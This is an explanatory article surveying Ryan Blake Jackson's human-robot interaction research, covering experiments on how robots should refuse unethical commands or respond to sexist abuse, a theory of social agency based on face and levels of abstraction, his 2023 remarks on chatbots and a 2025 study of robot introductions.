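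In their video, a robot called Sara encourages two young people to study robotics and says it would like to work with more women. The young man swears at it and says that girls belong in the kitchen. Each participant saw one of three replies:

| Style | Sara's reply |
|---|---|
| Avoidant | "I won't respond to that." |
| Reasoned | "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots." |
| Counterattacking | "No. You are an idiot. I wouldn't want to work with you anyway!" |

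The 225 participants came from universities in the United States (66), Sweden (82) and Japan (77). They rated Sara's credibility on 11 items, and the reasoned reply scored higher than the avoidant one (Bayes factor 7.9). The data also suggested that this advantage did not depend on country or gender. The comparison between the reasoned reply and the counterattack was inconclusive in the results, although Winkle and colleagues write in their discussion that the reasoned reply did better there too.

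The researchers also asked participants which of four responses a robot should give to such abuse. Empathy without an apology was the most popular in every country, chosen by 82% of American women and 57% of Japanese women. No woman in the United States or Sweden chose empathy with an apology, but it came second in Japan. An earlier Korean study had recommended empathy with an apology because it made abusers feel guiltier, whereas Winkle and colleagues were interested in onlookers. Their options did not include a reasoned reply, so their study can't show whether people would have preferred one.

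Jackson's dissertation covers the American part of the study, whose participants all came from the Colorado School of Mines, but its credibility result combines data from all three countries. The dissertation also reports that participants' views on how important it is to encourage girls to study computer science shifted slightly after the video, while the conference paper reports no evidence of an influence on gender bias. The shift was about the same whichever reply participants saw, so it is not a reason to choose one reply over another.

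### Refusals that appeal to roles

The refusals in Jackson's experiments on proportionality appeal to right and wrong in general. In *Towards A Role Ethics Approach to Command Rejection*, Wen, Jackson and colleagues tried an alternative based on Confucian ethics, in which people become good by reflecting on the duties of their roles. If someone tells a robot to punch Sean, it can give a norm-based refusal by saying that punching people is wrong, or a role-based refusal by saying that Sean is its friend and "a good friend wouldn't do that". The researchers expected role-based refusals to make listeners more reflective, because they would have to work out for themselves why a good friend wouldn't.

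In one study, 128 Americans saw a robot instructor respond to a request to help someone cheat. The robot answered with a question, a plain refusal or a rebuke, and each had a norm-based and a role-based version. The norm-based question was "Wouldn't that be cheating?" and the role-based one was "Would a good instructor do that?"

Both approaches increased participants' scores on a mindfulness questionnaire, but the norm-based one increased them more, which contradicted the main prediction. The two approaches did equally well on trust and made obeying the command seem less permissible by about the same amount. The role-based robot seemed better at its job, though the researchers were cautious about this because they had no control group.

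They suggest that Americans are more used to moral rules, or that rules provoke a quick emotional reaction while appeals to roles work more slowly. Another possible explanation is the blunter wording of the norm-based versions, which called the act "cheating" while the role-based ones just called it "that".

Briggs and colleagues suggest combining norms with appeals to roles, so that a robot would know both what is forbidden and what a good friend or instructor would do. Their fourth condition for accepting a command already requires the robot to understand its role.

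### Direct and indirect wording

Jackson's mild refusal was gentler than his harsh one, and it only hinted at the objection. More recent work from Williams's laboratory separates these two differences. Terran Mott led a 2024 experiment with 31 students at an engineering university, and Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated it online with 200 people in *We Don't Ask Such Things*. In their videos, a person asks a robot to do something wrong while a teammate is out of the room. The requests ranged from tampering with pay codes, cheating and bullying to a playful prank.

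The robot replied in one of four styles, and participants rated each reply from 1 to 7. In the harshness column, 4 means the reply matched the request, and lower numbers mean it was too polite.

| Style of refusal | Harshness for the request | Appropriateness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3.75 | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Direct but formal and deferential | 2.90 | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Informal and friendly | 3.39 | 5.24 | 4.63 |
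| Hinting | 3.35 | 5.14 | 4.05 |

Participants found the two direct styles more appropriate and more effective than the two indirect ones. Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", in which a robot should match the severity of its refusal to the offense, but choose only among direct wordings. If they are right, Jackson's mild question was a poor model for a gentle refusal, because a robot can be both direct and courteous.

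The study's evidence on proportionality is mixed. Mott and colleagues expected the best-matched style to change with the request, but found strong evidence that it did not, and concluded that their hypothesis about proportionality was not supported. However, their scale already measured harshness relative to the request, so if people care about proportionality, the same replies should seem softer after a worse request. The average rating did fall, from 3.88 for the prank to 2.83 for the pay codes.

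The ratings of the formal style are a bigger problem for Jackson's view. Participants rated it the most excessively polite of the four styles and also the most appropriate. People may notice that a robot is being gentle with someone and still prefer that it is. This fits his advice to err on the side of less face threat, but not his claim that robots should refuse more harshly when a command is seriously wrong. On average, participants found no style too harsh, so the study could not test the drawbacks of overreacting, for which Jackson's evidence is strongest.

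A robot also needs a way to choose its words. Briggs and colleagues describe software that generates several versions of a sentence, ranks them on criteria such as politeness, and weights those rankings according to the situation, though how to set the weights is an open question. The researchers advise against relying purely on neural language models such as GPT-3, because they want a system that explicitly models how people will interpret its words. The planner that Jackson later connected to DIARC could supply the reason for a refusal but could not choose its tone.

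### Objections to robots that rebuke people

Some participants in Mott and colleagues' study worried about the robot's power, asking whether it had authority over the team, like a manager, and who would hold it accountable. About 20 were concerned about the data the robot collected or who would see that data, including whether the robot would report people to their supervisors. The robot in the story also gave out the codes people needed to get paid, and a rebuke from a machine with that power is more threatening than the same words from a peer.

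Briggs and colleagues acknowledged that a low-status robot that rebukes someone in public may fail to influence the group and lose what status it had. They proposed an experiment that would present the robot as a person's subordinate, partner or boss, and expected people to accept harsher refusals from a robot of higher rank.

Another objection is that the robot may be wrong. It may misunderstand what is happening, or the speaker may not realize that the request would break a norm. Briggs and colleagues recommend that robots use a model of blame, such as one by Malle and colleagues that considers whether people caused a harm, whether they meant to, and why. An uncertain robot should soften its response or ask a question first. Any question should be about the speaker's reasons, not how to carry out the order.

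Another problem is whose norms the robot enforces. One participant in Mott and colleagues' study wanted to know more about the people who wrote the robot's code, in case their biases affected its responses. Briggs and colleagues accept that norms vary between cultures and that a robot's decision to refuse will depend on where it is. Jackson believes designers can deliberately use robots' influence on people's norms for good, but that doesn't settle who should choose the norms.

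## What kind of agent a talking machine is

Jackson's work on questions and refusals assumes that a robot's words can affect people socially. Human-robot interaction researchers often call such a robot a "social agent", but they do not agree on what the term means. In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams (2021) counted at least 45 papers at the field's main conference between 2011 and 2020 that used "social agent" or "social agency", often without defining it.

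Researchers who tried to measure social agency measured different things. One group asked people how trustworthy, intelligent and intentional a robot seemed, and another recorded where people looked. A third asked whether the robot seemed "real" and "like a living creature". Two experiments could therefore both find that some feature increases social agency even though they measured different things.

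Jackson and Williams wanted a definition of "social agent" that fit how researchers already used the term, because they doubted the field would adopt a very different one. It had to cover robots shaped like people, animals and machines, robots that could not speak, remotely controlled robots, and programs without a body. They defined a social agent as any agent capable of social action at some level of abstraction.

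### Levels of abstraction and the tests of agency

A level of abstraction is a set of features that an observer can know about, each with a defined range of possible values. A robot's user can observe its movements, speech and shape, while its developer also knows its algorithms. Two people may therefore disagree about whether a robot is an agent even though they mean the same thing by "agent".

The idea comes from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who used it in a theory of moral agency. Jackson and Williams also took over their three tests. At a given level, something is an agent if it has all of these properties:

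- Interactivity: it and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction.
- Adaptability: interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another.

Adaptability is a loose form of learning. At some levels, even a thermostat has it when someone sets a new temperature.

SnackBot, a humanlike robot that delivered snacks for several months, shows how the answer changes with the level. It steered itself, but a person chose its destinations and its lines, which came from prepared scripts, and moved its head and mouth. The table compares it with an imaginary version that behaves the same way without an operator.

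| Level | What the observer knows | SnackBot with its operator | The same robot without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Its behavior and appearance | Social agent | Social agent |
| Architecture | Also which people, computers and programs control it, but not how each one works | Not an agent by itself | Possibly an agent |
| Developer | Also the algorithms | Not an agent, though the robot and operator together might be | Not an agent |

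The architecture level is realistic for people who own a robot, or for participants in an experiment once the researchers have explained the setup. Jackson and Williams suggest that others who distinguish "perceived" from "actual" agency are really distinguishing the user's level from the developer's.

The robot does not qualify as an agent at the developer's level because it lacks adaptability. To a developer, most robots that learn are only updating their state according to fixed rules in their code. The paper applies this even to deep neural networks. Engineers may not understand how a network's state produces its behavior, but this gap in their knowledge does not make the network adaptable.

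This part of the theory is hard to defend. Jackson and Williams accept that humans are adaptable and see no reason why a future machine could not be. But any learning program runs on underlying code, so it is unclear how a future program could qualify as adaptable. They also acknowledge that if physics determines everything people do, humans are not agents at that level either. They dismiss that level as useless because nothing would be an agent there. A critic could make a similar complaint about a level at which no program can be an agent, although developers do look at robots that way.

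### Actions that affect face

A social action is any action that threatens or affirms someone's face, the public self-image that a harsh refusal can damage. This definition parallels Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent as one that can do good or harm. Almost all communication is social action, because just speaking to someone acknowledges that they are worth speaking to and takes up their time. SnackBot affirms face when it compliments a person's choice of snack and threatens face when it asks people to get out of the way.

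One attraction of face is that Brown and Levinson had already combined the factors behind face threat in a formula for the weight W of a threatening act:

W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

Here D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes in that culture and situation. If D and R are the same for both hearers, a robot's request to move threatens its owner's face more than the face of someone with no power over the robot. Nobody can put exact numbers on these terms, but the formula lets researchers describe robots as having more or less social agency.

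The recipient of a social action is a social patient, meaning anything that has face. Talking to a sleeping person is not a social action, even if the speaker believes the person is awake. Some early readers objected that the last living thing on Earth would then stop being a social agent. The researchers replied that agency is a capacity, so the survivor is still a social agent if its actions would affect someone's face if anyone were there.

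Robots can also be social patients, depending on the level at which they are viewed. If a robot reacts badly to insults and well to praise, its user may reasonably think it has face, while its developer knows it does not. The same applies to harm, since a robot can look hurt even though the researchers say current robots cannot feel pain.

### Rival definitions and excluded robots

Jackson and Williams disagree with other theorists mainly about whether social agency depends on what happens inside the robot. In Cristiano Castelfranchi's 1998 account, an action is social only if the actor has a goal and beliefs about how the action will serve it. Daniel Levin and colleagues' 2013 theory of how people attribute agency to robots also centers on goals and intentions. Jackson and Williams leave out these internal states because a user cannot observe them. Castelfranchi's definition could also exclude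 a neural dialogue system that does not explicitly represent goals, even though its insults might hurt people as much as those from a system that does.

People infer intentions from behavior all the time. Someone who pulls a door handle, for example, probably wants to get in. But the researchers argue that inferring this about a machine takes a bigger leap than inferring that the pull moved the handle, because a machine might tug handles without any goal. Their approach makes the definition easier to apply, but it treats a robot that insults people by accident the same as one that does so on purpose.

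Other theories put more weight on how people treat the robot. Alessandro Pollini holds that social agency emerges from interaction within a group and is rooted in imagination, so people can temporarily turn dolls, axes and houses into social agents. Jackson and Williams exclude these objects because they cannot respond to what people do. Morana Alač observed a robot in a classroom and concluded that it was both a thing and an agent, depending partly on how people touched it and talked about it. Jackson and Williams present their theory as compatible with hers, since they examine which features of the robot's behavior lead people to treat it that way.

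Katashi Nagao and Akikazu Takeuchi's narrower 1994 definition requires more than two participants and separates social interaction from problem solving, which would rule out much of the teamwork that HRI researchers study.

The new theory also excludes some robots that published studies call social agents, because these robots show users no sign of adapting. A remote-controlled robot may qualify more easily than a simple autonomous one, since its human operator can adapt. The researchers suggest the term "social actor" for machines that can affect face but lack autonomy or adaptability. They also ask authors either to say that they are using "social agent" informally or to specify a definition and a level of abstraction.

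So a theory meant to fit the field's usage would require some researchers to change theirs. It is also unclear how much the adaptability test helps explain Jackson's experiments. A rebuke can threaten someone's face whether or not the robot can learn, so the findings on refusals would make just as much sense if Pepper were only a social actor.

### Social skill without moral reasoning

Jackson and Williams treat social and moral agency as related but independent. They give a self-driving car as an example of a moral agent that is not social. People expect it to make moral decisions, such as whom to endanger in an unavoidable crash, but its communication hardly affects anyone's face. It would signal a turn even on an empty road because the law requires it. Kismet, a robot at MIT, is their example of a social agent that is not moral. It could look happy or disgusted when someone came in but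 could do little else.

The car is a more convincing example than Kismet. If Kismet's disgusted look hurts someone's feelings, it has done a small harm. Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, anything that passes the tests of agency and can do harm is a moral agent. The researchers partly allow for this by describing such robots as unable, "or barely able", to act morally. A robot that could insult people fluently would be harder to describe as amoral.

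Even so, the distinction points to a practical danger. Children usually become better at moral reasoning as they become more socially capable, so people have some reason to take one as a sign of the other. But engineers can give a robot social skills without moral competence. People might then assume that a robot that converses well can also handle moral decisions, and they could trust it too much when a mistake matters. The researchers offered this as a prediction and called for experiments to test it. If the prediction is right, developers who give a robot social skills also need to give it a corresponding degree of moral competence.

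### Remarks on language models

Jackson raised a similar concern about chatbots in October 2023, when Fennell interviewed him for Colorado College's magazine. He advised against using ChatGPT like a search engine because "statistically likely language is not the same as factually likely content". He had seen screenshots of it producing the false claim that no country's name begins with V. That mistake is easy to spot, and he worried more about invented citations that look like references to real academic papers.

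These remarks describe the chatbots of 2023. Language models are much more capable now, and many can search the web and open a source before citing it. Jackson's explanation is still a good reason to check that a reference exists and supports the claim, but it is little help in estimating how often current models make citation errors.

He accepted some uses of language models in the college. He thought social scientists could use them to study how people write online, and he had seen artists use AI well, but he said rigorous work of this kind requires understanding the model. He also wanted graduates to use what they knew about AI to benefit society, not just for novelty or profit, and to be able to question speculative claims about its future.

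Jackson considered "asocial and non-linguistic" models less risky for students. His examples included random forests that classify stars and galaxies, and software that looks for anomalies in seismic data. These models do not produce fluent falsehoods, but they can cause other harm. In the same article, his colleague Janet Burge pointed out that facial recognition misidentifies Black faces more often than white ones. Jackson himself had used a random forest to show what an eavesdropper could learn from an Amazon Echo.

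On February 19, 2024, Jackson spoke about AI on the Colorado College campus with two other computer scientists, Cory Scott and Ben Nye. *Don’t Forget the Block 6 First Monday Speakers on Artificial Intelligence* advertised a talk on the history of machine intelligence, how the systems work, recent industry developments, and how to balance powerful technology with social benefit.

### Research plans and the study of introductions

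When Jackson and Williams published their theory, researchers had no validated way to measure social agency as the pair defined it. An early survey covered "perceived moral agency", but Jackson and Williams thought some of its questions did not distinguish being a moral agent from being morally good.

In the last chapter of his dissertation, Jackson proposed two experiments on the theory. In one, he would tell people different amounts about how a robot works and see whether this changed their view of it as a social agent. In the other, he would vary how strongly the robot threatened or affirmed face. The experiments could show whether the theory matches how people think about robots, but they could not prove the definition right or wrong, because people may use the term differently from researchers.

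He was also building software to respond to sexist remarks in proportion to their severity. In a small pilot study, its severity estimates agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another. For another ongoing project, he and his colleagues had collected data in three countries on how people perceive physical abuse of robots, with attention to gender.

Another plan was to expand a short 2021 paper on the principle of procreative beneficence, which holds that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. Other scholars had suggested applying the principle to robots with their own well-being. Jackson and Williams argued that what is best for such a robot may be bad for society, for example when choosing its gender presentation.

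Few of these plans seem to have led to publications. Jackson's own list, *Conference and Journal Papers*, archived in February 2025, had no entry later than 2023 and included neither of the proposed experiments nor the longer paper. An August 2024 copy of his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Ryan Blake Jackson*, listed nothing after 2022. Both pages may be out of date. Work published after the dissertation includes a 2022 paper on software for working out what a speaker is referring to and the two workshop papers with his Harvey Mudd students.

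His most recent known study concerns "mental models of robot identity", one of the interests he lists on *About Blake*. In summer 2025, he and the Colorado College students Owen McGann and Yousef Sengal tested how a robot's introduction affects people's opinion of it. Previous experiments had compared personal and impersonal introductions and found mixed results, but a person had always delivered the introduction or supposedly written it. A robot in an airport or a museum may have to introduce itself because nobody is available to do it.

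The online experiment used a 2×2 design in which either a person or the robot gave a personal or impersonal introduction. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness, likeability, humanlike qualities and moral status (roughly, how much its interests matter morally). According to Colorado College, the ratings showed "very little difference between conditions". The team called this excellent news for designers because it suggested that findings about introductions by people also apply to introductions by robots.

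Similar averages are not enough to support that conclusion. Small differences may mean that introductions have little effect, or that the experiment was too small or imprecise to detect one. To show that the conditions are practically equivalent, the researchers would need to show that even the largest plausible difference is too small to matter. The college's account gives neither the range of plausible differences nor the number of participants.

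Neither the style of the introduction nor the speaker made much difference to the ratings. This is consistent with the team's view, but it could also happen if people watching online paid little attention to the introduction. The strongest evidence that the earlier findings carry over would be a personal introduction that changed the ratings by the same amount whoever gave it. The study also doesn't test the theory of social agency, because participants didn't rate whether the robot could affect anyone's face.

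McGann and Sengal presented the work at the college's summer research symposium on September 26, 2025, under the title "You Never Get a Second Chance to Make a First Impression" (Colorado College, *Student Research and Internship Symposium*, 2025). In January 2026, the team still had qualitative data to analyze and was preparing the paper for submission. The paper does not seem to have come out yet.
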